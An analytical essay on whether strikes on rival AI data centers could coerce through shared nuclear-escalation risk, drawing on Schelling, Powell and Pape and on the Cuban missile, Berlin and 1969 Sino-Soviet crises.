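# Whether strikes on AI data centers carry enough escalation risk to coerce

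## How a shared risk of disaster can coerce

An AI data center is a large building full of specialized chips, on which companies train and run AI models. The total capacity of those chips, or compute, limits what anyone can build, so a government that feared a rival's lead in AI might try to stop it by wrecking the rival's data centers. In 2025 a proposal named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) based a theory of deterrence on that possibility. Besides doing physical damage, such an attack might start a chain of reprisals that neither government could stop and that ended in nuclear war. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that this kind of danger can make a rival give way, even though neither side would choose war. Two camps disagree about whether attacks on data centers would create enough of that danger. One considers the attacks too slow, too limited and too remote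 from nuclear forces. The other replies that they would hit assets a government regards as strategic, and that a government losing those assets might begin to think about its nuclear weapons.

### Why a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe

Coercion means using threats to change what a rival does, either by keeping it from starting something (deterrence) or by making it stop or undo something (compellence). In both cases the rival has to believe the threat, and nuclear weapons make threats hard to believe.

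In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2003) starts with two states that each have a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that it could still use to retaliate after being attacked. Either state can make the other's losses exceed any possible gain, so a credible threat to do so would settle the dispute. But a state that carried out the threat would be destroyed in return, and both know it. Since both have the same weapon, it isn't obvious why their arsenals should give either side any leverage.

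Some threats are believable because they call for no calculation. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) contrasts two British examples. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had weighed the costs again first. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, however, was a matter of policy, and threats of that kind can sound like bluffs. A threat to fight a nuclear war over a rival's computing project is much closer to the Polish case.

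One remedy is for the threatener to give up its own ability to back down. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) describes the American troops in Europe as a trip wire. Moscow could see from their presence that a European war would involve the United States whether or not the United States wished it. But a commitment to certain suicide is hard to arrange and disastrous if it goes wrong, so Schelling proposed something weaker, the threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener raises the risk of war, rather than promising to start one, by starting or joining a confrontation in which the last step to war is partly outside its control.

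Schelling illustrates this kind of coercion with a rowing boat. A passenger who threatens to drown everyone unless his companion rows will convince nobody. Rocking the boat may well convince the companion, because the boat could tip over whether the passenger wants it to or not, and the companion can end the rocking by rowing. Schelling similarly describes the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, where someone may slip despite his best efforts and drag down whoever is roped to him. In brinkmanship, each side raises the shared risk until one gives way.

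For a shared risk to coerce, the uncertainty has to lie in events, though the threatener's preferences can be plain. Keeping the enemy guessing about a decision is different, because if a government announces that it may or may not go to war, as it sees fit, its rival will reasonably guess that it will choose not to.

Such a threat can also arise without anyone designing it. Governments put forces on alert in a crisis as a precaution, but alerts make false alarms more dangerous, and a rival who understands this has a reason to be cautious. Schelling warns that a month of crisis without war doesn't show the crisis was safe, just as surviving one turn of Russian roulette doesn't show the game is safe. The same warning applies to any short record of attacks. If each of ten attacks carried a 10% risk of disaster, there would still be about a one in three chance that none of them caused one.

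### Four reasons a government might stop

Suppose one state strikes the data centers where a rival is training a powerful model, and the rival abandons the project. The rival might have done so for any of four reasons.

Strikes on data centers could lead a rival to stop its AI project in four ways. They work by denial if they destroy so much compute that the project can no longer succeed in time, even if the rival fears nothing further. They work by punishment if the project could still succeed, but the losses of money, electricity or lives, with more to come, are so great that it is no longer worth having. With a deliberate threat of larger war, the attacker says it will choose to widen the war if the work continues, and the rival believes it. With shared, uncontrolled risk, strikes and counterstrikes make a catastrophic war more likely even though nobody threatens to choose one, and the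 rival stops to end that danger.

One attack can do all of these at once, so it can be hard to tell which one made a government yield. A government that halts a project after its chips are destroyed has probably yielded to denial, whatever the level of military alert at the time. If it halts with most of its chips intact, it has yielded to something else, and we would need to know what it feared to tell whether that was shared risk, the only one of these that depends on Schelling's mechanism.

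### How much risk a government will bear

Say that success in the project is worth $W$ to the government pursuing it, that giving way costs it $Y$, and that the disaster, if events get out of hand, costs it $D$. Let $r$ be the probability of disaster between now and success. A government that persists gets $W$ with probability $1-r$ and loses $D$ with probability $r$. A government that gives way loses $Y$ for certain. So it persists as long as

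$$(1-r)W - rD \ge -Y,$$

which rearranges to

$$r \le \frac{W+Y}{W+D}.$$

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the highest probability of disaster that the government will accept rather than give way. Powell derives the same expression in different notation and calls it the state's resolve. Schelling's 1960 book gives a special case in which the target loses nothing by complying, gains one unit by defying the threat safely and loses $X$ units if punished. The threat then works only if the probability of punishment exceeds $1/(1+X)$.

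Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is a gain of $W=10$, war is a loss of $D=90$, and giving way loses nothing ($Y=0$). The critical risk is then 10/100, or 10%, because at that risk persisting is worth 9 minus 9, the same as giving way. Now suppose the government comes to believe that whoever falls behind in AI will be at the winner's mercy, so that giving way is a loss of 40. The critical risk rises to 50/100, or 50%. Fear of falling behind has made the government willing to tolerate five times the risk, although the gain from success and the loss from war haven't changed.

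If a government would lose 90 by giving way, as much as it would lose in the war, the critical risk reaches 100%, and nothing short of certain disaster would make it give way. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to coerce a rival over AI. The coercer is willing to attack because it believes the technology will decide who dominates, and a rival that shares this belief will be willing to hold out for the same reason.

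The formula assumes that a government which persists and avoids disaster is sure to succeed, but real projects can fail. If strikes had cut the chance of success to one half, and failure meant the same loss of 40 as giving way, the critical risk in the second example would drop from 50% to about 33%. Partial denial therefore makes a threat of shared risk more effective, because a government has less reason to risk disaster for a project that is less likely to succeed.

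Time affects the government's decision through $r$. At a risk of 2% a month, the chance of disaster is about 6% over three months and about 21.5% over twelve ($1-0.98^{12}$). A government with a critical risk of 10% ought to give way if its project needs another year, but finish if it needs only three months. If its critical risk were 50%, the danger would have to last almost three years to exceed it. The government can weigh only the risk still ahead, not the risk it has already survived, so a slow danger coerces less as the project nears completion. After nine months of a twelve-month project, the remaining risk is only about 6%.

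The danger must also stop when the target complies. Schelling saw this as a special difficulty of compellence. A deterrent threat requires no action until the rival crosses a line, but a threat meant to make a rival stop often has to start causing harm or danger before the rival acts. The risk must then be small enough for both sides to tolerate for as long as compliance takes. His ideal instrument is a box containing a roulette wheel that has a known chance each day of setting off total war. Its owner cannot switch it off, and it stops only when the rival meets the demand.

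In real confrontations, giving way doesn't remove the risk entirely. In the first example above, suppose that a 5% chance of war would remain even if the government gave way, because the two sides had already started shooting and had other quarrels. Giving way is now worth minus 4.5 instead of zero, so the highest risk of war the government will accept by persisting rises from 10% to 14.5%. Danger that would remain after compliance doesn't give the government much reason to comply, however frightening it is.

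### Why the same risk restrains the attacker

An attacker that threatens a shared disaster is also exposed to it. Schelling works out what this means for the attacker, and the earlier numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the attacker gains 10 if its rival complies, gains nothing if the rival defies it and no war follows, and loses 90 if war comes. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the rival will defy any threat, because the attacker has misjudged it or because the rival can't control its own agents. A threat of certain war if the rival defies it is then worth 8 minus 18, a loss of 10, so the attacker would do better to make no threat. A threat that carries a 10% risk of war if the rival defies it is worth 8 minus 1.8, a gain of 6.2. The attacker should run the smallest risk that will persuade the rival, because any additional risk also endangers the attacker.

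Powell turned this into a contest between two states, each of which knows its own critical risk but can only guess at the other's. The danger grows for as long as the crisis lasts, and each state decides how long to hold out. Powell compares this to an auction in which the states bid with risk. The higher bidder wins, but both states run the risk until the lower bidder quits. If both know which of them will tolerate more danger, there is no crisis, because the less determined state can see that it would run a risk and still lose. Crises happen when each state thinks it may be the more determined one.

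Even then, the states usually stop far short of their critical risk, which is the most a state would accept if accepting it guaranteed victory. They stop early because, in a real crisis, holding on a little longer only somewhat improves the chance that the other side will quit first. In Powell's illustrative case, each side believes there is an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10% or less, and a state whose own critical risk is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. So a modest risk may be enough to end a confrontation, but the state that backs down may well be the attacker.

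How fast the danger grows matters when the contest has a deadline. Powell reports a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff which suggests that the speed doesn't matter if the contest can last until one state quits, because both states drop out sooner when the danger grows faster, and the total risk they run stays the same. But a project to build an AI system has a finishing date. If the danger grows too slowly to reach the most risk the builder will accept before that date, the builder will finish the system.

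In the basic model, states can't choose how dangerous to make the crisis, and their military strength plays no part. Powell's later *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds a trade-off in which using more force also raises the risk of disaster. The more likely it is that the defender cares more about the outcome than the challenger does, the less force the challenger uses. Where extra force raises the risk more sharply, large conflicts become rarer and small ones more common, a pattern known as the stability-instability paradox. If this pattern carries over to data centers, the most likely attacks are those that feel safe, which create the least shared danger to exploit.

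Duration also matters because a longer fight leaves more time for escalation. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) models this risk, and takes as an epigraph Schelling's remark that a main consequence of limited war is to raise the risk of larger war. In the model, a conventional fight can end at any moment in victory for one side or in a nuclear exchange, and each ending has its own rate per unit of time. Evenly matched opponents fight for longer, so their fight is more likely to end in a nuclear exchange. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the nuclear danger is 2% a month. If the fighting would otherwise last one month on average, the chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is about 2%. If it would otherwise last a year on average, the chance is about 19%.

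States that understand this have a motive to finish quickly. Schram interprets the Soviet Union's crushing of the Hungarian revolution in 1956 as an example, in which it used large-scale force decisively so that no long crisis could develop. A single raid on a few buildings would be over quickly, but a campaign would last longer if the attacker had to strike again every few months as the rival rebuilt.

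### Where the element of chance comes from

Schelling's argument works only if a war can begin without any government choosing it. Powell notes that Schelling illustrated this possibility with what people then knew about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but offered no systematic evidence that events could get out of control. Later research on accidents and on the command of nuclear forces has supplied much of that evidence.

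The most obvious source of this risk is error. Warning systems sometimes fail, and Schram points out that states at war are more likely to mistake a faulty signal for an attack. Soldiers can also misread maps, follow a faulty satellite receiver, or go further than their leaders wanted, making a dispute over a secondary issue look like a fight for survival. Even normal military operations can have this effect. Armies in a long war tend to attack communications and command networks, and if the enemy's nuclear forces depend on those networks, the enemy may fear that it is losing its ability to retaliate. Analysts call this kind of escalation inadvertent because nobody intended the step that the other side thinks it has seen.

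Even a government of calm and responsible people also can't predict exactly what it will do in a crisis. Schelling observes that a decision may depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies the staff have finished, and whether officials with delegated authority decide as the president would. Some legal questions stay open until a crisis arrives, and secrecy limits how much anyone can rehearse.

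Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), treat leaders as central to the risk. They sort its sources into accidents, self-control and control of others, and argue that someone still has a choice in all three. Short of an automatic doomsday machine, a false alarm or a rogue pilot could lead to nuclear war only if a leader overreacted. Fear, anger, humiliation or a wish for revenge can lead people to do what they would earlier have ruled out. People differ widely in how well they master such feelings, and no rival can be sure how a given leader will behave under strain. Pauly and McDermott argue that this uncertainty is what makes the risk of disaster useful for coercion.

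Schelling's list of causes includes panic, madness and mischief, and he writes about the intellectual and emotional limits of leaders on the brink of war, so Pauly and McDermott's charge that he leaves human beings out seems too strong. The two add an explanation of how a shared risk of disaster can coerce while leaders keep full command of their weapons, and it suits data centers rather well. Destroying a data center does not itself launch a missile. Any danger would come from what the victim thinks the attack means and what angry or frightened people then decide to do. McDermott (2026) argues that new weapons, including AI and hypersonic missiles, make misperception and time pressure worse.

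### Two objections

One objection is that leaders stay in control, so there is no gamble to exploit. Powell himself made a similar argument in a 1985 article that Pauly and McDermott quote. He argued that the threat that leaves something to chance relies on a particular irrational act, and that if the act is implausible, nothing is left to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that frightened or humiliated people do make such choices, which shows that the risk exceeds zero but not that it exceeds 10%, let alone 50%. A government that cares only moderately about its AI project may heed a small chance of a leader losing his temper, but for one that thinks its survival depends on AI, that chance would have to be much larger.

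The other objection comes from the history of bombing. Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, studied more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that success comes from attacking the enemy's military strategy, not its economy, people or leaders. He distinguished four strategies: punishment, denial (thwarting the enemy's military strategy), decapitation (attacking the leadership) and "risk", in which the attacker threatens civilians with gradually escalating bombing. He found that only denial works in conventional wars. If data centers count as part of the economy, his findings suggest that bombing them would coerce only to the extent that it stopped the project.

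A later Air University essay, also titled *Bombing to Win*, faults Pape for judging air operations in isolation from the operations around them, and War on the Rocks reports that scholars often found his four categories too mechanistic. These criticisms may strengthen the case for some uses of airpower, but they don't specifically support Schelling's argument about shared risk.

A better reply is that Pape and Schelling mean different things by "risk." In Pape's strategy, the attacker decides when the bombing gets worse and can stop it. Schelling's risk is the chance of a war that neither side decides on, and a study of conventional campaigns can't show that such a danger fails to coerce. But this reply works only if the attack could really lead to nuclear war. An attack on data centers would use conventional weapons or sabotage. If escalation from there to nuclear use would take many steps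 and be easy to stop, the attack is a conventional bombing campaign, and Pape's evidence applies to it.

Some writers doubt that shared danger is what coerces, even between nuclear powers. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional threats succeed against a nuclear-armed rival when the challenger can achieve its operational aim without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid. On this view, a good option applies pressure with less of the danger that tends to accompany it, whereas Schelling's theory treats that danger as the source of the pressure. The chapter *Standoffs*, on crisis bargaining, argues that nuclear weapons are poor tools of coercion, and that a target is more likely to concede without a fight when it faces inevitable defeat or losses it can't bear.

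A shared risk of disaster can coerce a target only if its leaders believe the risk exists. Seibt (2026) applies Schelling's idea to Taiwan and thinks shared risk might sustain deterrence there, but calls this precarious because it depends entirely on what Chinese leaders calculate and assume. If an attacker believes its strikes have brought both countries close to disaster, but the target's leaders see only a contained nuisance, the attacker bears the risk without gaining a concession.

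### Four questions to put to each case

According to Powell, brinkmanship requires that both sides see some outcome as worse than giving in, and that their steps can raise the risk of that outcome without making it certain. These two conditions, combined with the arithmetic of critical risk and what Schram's model implies about where the fighting happens, yield four questions to ask about any attack on a data center or any similar earlier case.

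- Could events slip from both governments' control into a disaster that both dread? If either side can halt the escalation whenever it likes, there is no gamble. If the victim fears defeat in the AI race as much as it fears the war, there is a gamble and it won't care.
- Would compliance end the danger? A victim that expects more attacks whatever it does, or that is already in a war with other causes, gains little safety by stopping its project.
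- Does the danger mount fast enough to matter? The comparison is between the risk still to come before the project is finished and the victim's critical risk, so a slow danger may be serious and still fail to coerce.
- How close does the attack come to nuclear forces? Schram expects the rate of nuclear danger to be higher when the fighting takes place near critical nuclear infrastructure, and when the states involved are prone to accidents or have handed launch decisions to subordinates or machines. Distance on a map is only part of it. A data center a thousand miles from the nearest missile could still share a network or a power supply with the people who command it.

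## Where the danger came from in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The confrontation lasted thirteen days and became the standard example of Schelling's uncontrolled risk. Norris (2012) writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that people generally agree the world has never come closer to nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war "between one out of three and even," according to Russia Matters' *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds*. Nobody can check that estimate, but if Kennedy believed it, he had a strong reason to want the crisis over.

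### How the two militaries came into contact

Kennedy's first public move was fairly mild. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of weapons shipments to Cuba, which he called a quarantine, and put off the air strike that several advisers wanted. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, could respond by holding his ships back, and he mostly did. But as part of the quarantine, American destroyers and aircraft also searched for Soviet submarines in the western Atlantic, and neither leader could follow every encounter.

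American forces also went on alert. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles, moved to DEFCON 2, one step short of war. The alert was partly a message, and a History News Network review of a book by the historian Theodore Voorhees calls it an unmistakable sign to Moscow of its peril. The alert also had side effects that had little to do with sending a message, such as fighter planes in Alaska carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles.

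Some of those fighters took off on 27 October, the most dangerous day, to escort home an American U-2 spy plane. It had lost its way while sampling the air near the North Pole for traces of Soviet nuclear tests and had flown over Siberia, and Soviet fighters had gone up to intercept it. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that collects declassified documents, counts this among the flashpoints that the leaders didn't control. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

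Also on 27 October, a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Officers on the island had given the order without asking Moscow, but some of Kennedy's advisers took it for a deliberate escalation. They had agreed beforehand that the United States would respond to such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but Kennedy decided to wait.

Slow communications made it harder for each side to tell what the other meant. A conciliatory letter that Khrushchev sent on 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Washington, and a second letter with stiffer terms arrived before Kennedy had answered the first. When Khrushchev finally agreed to remove the missiles, Moscow radio broadcast his reply to save time.

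Recent historians tend to attribute the danger to incidents like these. In a report for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP 2008), Michael Dobbs argues that the real risk of war came from events outside the two leaders' plans. Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok find blunders in the Soviet operation itself, using planning papers that the Russian defense ministry declassified in 2022. Those papers include instructions for dealing with foreign ships, according to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*.

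### The torpedo on B-59

The most famous near miss involved B-59, one of four Soviet diesel submarines that had left port on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The crews endured extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns (National Security Archive, 2012). On 27 October American ships found B-59 and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) notes that the Navy did not know the submarine had a nuclear weapon.

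The surviving testimony gives little support to the idea that the officers of B-59 voted on whether to fire, and the witnesses disagree about when the dangerous moment came. In the familiar story, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Arms Control Wonk (2010) calls this the most important vote in the history of the nuclear age.

In one version, told by Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, the danger arose underwater, when explosions around the hull drove the captain, Valentin Savitsky, to order his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) relays Orlov's account that Savitsky shouted that they would die but sink the enemy, then controlled his temper, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced.

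The National Security Archive (2022) gives more weight to a version in which the danger came after exhausted batteries forced B-59 to surface. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, recalled in 1997 that aircraft flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 cannon shells. Savitsky, blinded, couldn't understand what was happening. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had started and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

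Neither Ketov nor Orlov saw that exchange. Arkhipov did, but he described the dive only as something that could have happened, left out his own part, and was trying to rebut what he considered a smear on the Soviet navy. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962 doesn't mention the incident. The National Security Archive infers that they meant to keep it secret, but the omission would also be consistent with a less dramatic incident. It seems that, at a minimum, a captain under great strain believed for a few minutes that he might be at war, with a nuclear weapon aboard and no quick way to ask Moscow. This could have led to nuclear use without a decision by either head of government, as Schelling's theory requires, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely that was.

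The incident on B-59 also can't have persuaded either leader to settle, because neither knew about it. They can only have reacted to dangers they knew about or could imagine, such as the alerts, the two U-2s and the prospect of an American attack on Cuba.

### Why both leaders gave ground

Under the deal of 28 October, Khrushchev removed his missiles from Cuba. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade the island and secretly to take American Jupiter missiles (fifteen, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*) out of Turkey.

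Khrushchev may have conceded simply because his side was weaker. According to History News Network, Voorhees argues that both leaders knew the United States had about twenty times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesnt Matter*, reply that Kennedy came to see nuclear superiority as useless for coercion. The deal partly supports them, because superiority doesn't explain why Kennedy also made concessions, including one awkward enough that he hid it. Fear of a shared disaster explains both sides' concessions better. But the United States could have bombed or invaded Cuba with conventional forces, so Khrushchev might have lost the missiles anyway. The crisis therefore involved both shared risk and denial, and it's hard to say how much each contributed.

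Historians also disagree about how close war came, as two books reviewed in *Defensive, Not Aggressive* (Cockburn, 2021) show. In *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*, Voorhees concludes that much of the leaders' rhetoric was posturing and that neither intended to start a nuclear war. Serhii Plokhy thinks the world escaped very narrowly and by luck, and draws attention to the delegation of authority to launch tactical nuclear weapons. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Schelling's mechanism works on leaders who don't want war, and Voorhees's evidence about what the leaders wanted doesn't settle whether a captain or a missile crew might have started one anyway.

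Complying also made the Soviet Union safer. American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving on ships' decks, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine on 20 November. A government that agreed to stop an AI project would have a harder time proving it had stopped. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns that chips and buildings are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter just as much and is far harder to see.

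### The case that data centers are different

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists ways China might try to stop an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The list runs from cyberattacks through hired saboteurs, assassinations and missile strikes to nuclear weapons, and Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. The milder attacks needn't bring alerted nuclear forces into contact. A criminal whom Chinese agents pay to cut a fiber-optic cable, for example, has no nuclear weapon to fire if he panics.

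Sabotage can also unfold over months. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that, by most projections, automated AI research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals plenty of time to disrupt the work. Delaney expects China to start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before all-out war.

A strike on a data center might damage only property. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends putting data centers far from cities so that an attack harms few people. In that case, the owner would lose chips and a building, which are expensive but replaceable, and the public would have no deaths to avenge.

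Each government could also pause after every move and decide what to do next. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller cites strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. He is certain that some attacks on AI would be too subtle, limited or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response.

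If this is right, an attacker can hurt an AI project without either country losing control of events, so Schelling's mechanism can't help the attack succeed. Others disagree. Some argue that a government might treat data centers as strategic assets that its nuclear doctrine protects, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contends that deterring AI projects could itself raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

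### Little damage, great danger

The argument from property damage is the weakest, because the two sides destroyed very little in 1962. Anderson was the only American killed by enemy fire, and the practice depth charges were meant to make noise. A missile strike on one large data center could destroy more property than both sides did in those thirteen days. The danger came from what each government feared the other would do next. Delaney similarly argues that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended.

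Casualties still matter. Kennedy held back after one pilot's death, but he would have found that much harder after two hundred deaths. Remote sites would probably make restraint easier for the attacked country's leaders, but they wouldn't guarantee it.

### Berlin was slow and still dangerous

Schelling developed his theory with a slow crisis in mind. According to Arms Control Wonk (2017), the strategic debate of those years was entirely about defending West Berlin, a Western enclave deep inside East Germany. NATO could not hold the city against Soviet troops, so any promise to defend it implied nuclear war.

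In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin. The deadline passed and talks failed. He renewed the demand in June 1961, and the East Germans began building the Wall that August. In October an American official on his way to the opera refused to show his papers to East German guards. Within days, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall. They stayed for about sixteen hours, until Kennedy and Khrushchev arranged through a private channel for both sides to pull back.

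The tank standoff at Checkpoint Charlie came 35 months after Khrushchev's Berlin ultimatum. If the chance of war had been 1% in each of those months (an invented figure), the total chance would have been about 30%, not far below one in three, the low end of Kennedy's estimate for Cuba. The real risk surely varied more, with long quiet periods and a few very dangerous hours. Small disputes have time to grow into standoffs during a slow crisis, although diplomats also have more time to negotiate.

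In Berlin, two nuclear-armed alliances had troops within sight of each other the whole time. A year of broken cables and corrupted training runs wouldn't create that kind of standoff unless the victim responded by moving its forces, so Berlin doesn't show that slow sabotage would be just as dangerous. Slow sabotage would also give the victim a way out that Khrushchev didn't have, because over several months it could move its AI work underground or spread it across many sites, two options that Delaney mentions. It would then have less reason to fear the next attack.

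However, the attacker may not believe it has months. In 1962 some of the missiles were close to working, and Kennedy's advisers knew that an air strike would be riskier once they were operational. An attacker watching a rival's AI project might face a similar deadline without knowing when it would come. In AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that a sudden breakthrough could happen before anyone detects it, so a fearful government might strike early on poor evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years may well be correct, but it would calm a crisis only if the attacker believed it.

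### Who gets to pause

Kennedy and Khrushchev tried hard to prevent escalation. Kennedy chose the quarantine over bombing and didn't retaliate for Anderson's death. Khrushchev kept most of his ships away from the quarantine line and forbade his commander in Cuba to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission. The two men could limit their own decisions, but this didn't stop local officers from shooting down one U-2 or a pilot from getting lost in another.

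The crisis partly supports Mueller's view that wars don't start by accident. Repeated accidents in October 1962 did not lead to war, because people chose restraint each time. But much depended on those choices. If Kennedy had followed the agreed plan after Anderson's death, the United States would have bombed Soviet troops, and a historian could have described the war that followed as deliberate.

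Mistakes are likely in sabotage campaigns too. Malware can spread beyond its target, and a hired criminal can kill people he was told to avoid. But the first mistake can't itself be a nuclear explosion, as it could have been on B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. Both governments would therefore have at least one more decision to make before disaster.

A pause is less useful to a government that doesn't know what has happened. Leaders can now talk within minutes, but they can't establish by telephone who damaged a power line, or whether anyone did. Mueller notes that many attacks on AI could stay covert. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, thinks confrontations over AI could be more dangerous than the one in 1962 and have less clear rules of engagement. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, fears a hair-trigger balance in which each side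 studies the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity.

An attacker can plan its own pauses but not its victim's, so it is hard to predict the victim's reply from a limited first move. Although Mueller is skeptical about accidental war, he warns that a small war can grow out of something smaller and turn into a big one.

### Distance from nuclear forces

The strongest of these contrasts, at least for covert sabotage, is that no nuclear forces are at the scene. In 1962 the quarantine and the alert put nuclear weapons in the hands of people who were frightened, lost or out of touch, and a cyberattack on a training run would not do that. But Kennedy ordered the alert in response to the missiles. A government that had just lost several buildings to foreign missiles might likewise alert its nuclear forces within the hour, and the attacker might then do the same, so the two sides' nuclear forces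 could come into contact after the attack.

Mueller says that a threshold for a nuclear response exists but that nobody, including the attacker, is likely to know in advance where it lies. This uncertainty gives an attacker that wants safety a reason to stay well below the threshold. It is also useful to an attacker that wants to coerce through shared risk, but only if the attack comes close enough to the threshold to frighten both sides.

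The smallest attacks are the safest but also the least likely to stop a large AI program. Mueller thinks crippling America's AI industry by physical force would take more than a few small attacks with low casualties. Mazarr goes further and says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If an attacker began by cutting cables and the project kept running, it would have to accept failure or move toward larger attacks, for which the comparison with 1962 is much less reassuring.

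## Threats and attacks against nuclear programs since 1969

Governments have threatened and attacked one another's nuclear programs for more than fifty years. These threats and attacks are the closest precedents for an attack on a rival's AI program, because a nuclear program also depends on a few expensive sites and might change the balance of power once it succeeds. In most cases the target had no nuclear weapons. The exception is China, which the Soviet Union threatened in 1969, five years after the first Chinese nuclear test.

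### From a border clash to a nuclear alert

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. Soviet forces retaliated on 15 March with tanks, aircraft and about 10,000 artillery rounds. Gerson argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) that Mao Zedong intended the ambush as a single warning that China could not be bullied, and didn't expect the fighting to escalate. Soviet leaders thought that a country willing to attack a much stronger neighbor might do anything.

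Moscow then offered border talks while threatening China. It boasted of its nuclear rockets in Mandarin radio broadcasts, and in June it moved bombers to Siberia and Mongolia and practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear sites. Beijing wasn't impressed. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had told Mao in April that the Soviets were putting on an empty show of strength. China would negotiate only if Moscow first admitted that the treaties fixing the border were "unequal."

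Chinese leaders became much more worried in August. On the 13th, Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush in Xinjiang, in the far west. On the 18th, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials put similar questions to foreign communist parties, and on 27 August CIA director Richard Helms told reporters about some of these approaches. The same day, the Chinese leadership set up a group to plan the evacuation of cities, and the next day it ordered the border provinces to mobilize.

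Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September. On 7 October China formally agreed to border talks without its old precondition, and the talks opened on 20 October.

Agreeing to talk did not reassure the Chinese leaders, who noticed that Kosygin had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. Lin Biao, the defense minister, expected an attack on 1 October, China's national day. When none came, he and his colleagues concluded that it must still be coming. They then feared that the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators might carry nuclear weapons. Mao left for Wuhan, and other leaders scattered to the provinces or to bunkers. On 18 October Lin put the armed forces on alert without first getting Mao's approval. His order included the missile force, and even covered a type of missile that wasn't yet operational. Gerson writes that this is the only time China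 has alerted its nuclear weapons.

President Nixon secretly ordered American nuclear forces to go on alert in the same month. The purpose is still disputed. FAS's *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* gives one proposed explanation, that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet strike on China. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote afterwards that he didn't know what the exercise was for, so a Soviet or Chinese officer watching it would have had to guess.

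### What China was afraid of

Gerson calls the outcome a rare success for nuclear compellence. He gives strong evidence that fear led Beijing to negotiate, but Chinese leaders mostly feared a deliberate Soviet surprise attack. Mao and Lin compared Kosygin's visit to the Japanese diplomacy that preceded Pearl Harbor. They thought Moscow might choose nuclear war, whereas Schelling had in mind the risk of a crisis getting out of control. The most chaotic episode, Lin's alert, came eleven days after China had agreed to negotiate, so it can't have caused that concession.

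Chance played some part. The border fighting could have grown without an order from either capital. Documents at the National Security Archive record the American official John Holdridge telling a Soviet diplomat that a junior lieutenant's wrong decision might widen it. Moscow's hints were also vague enough to leave Beijing unsure what they meant. But Beijing was mainly unsure what the Politburo would decide, and had much less reason to think the Politburo might lose control of its forces.

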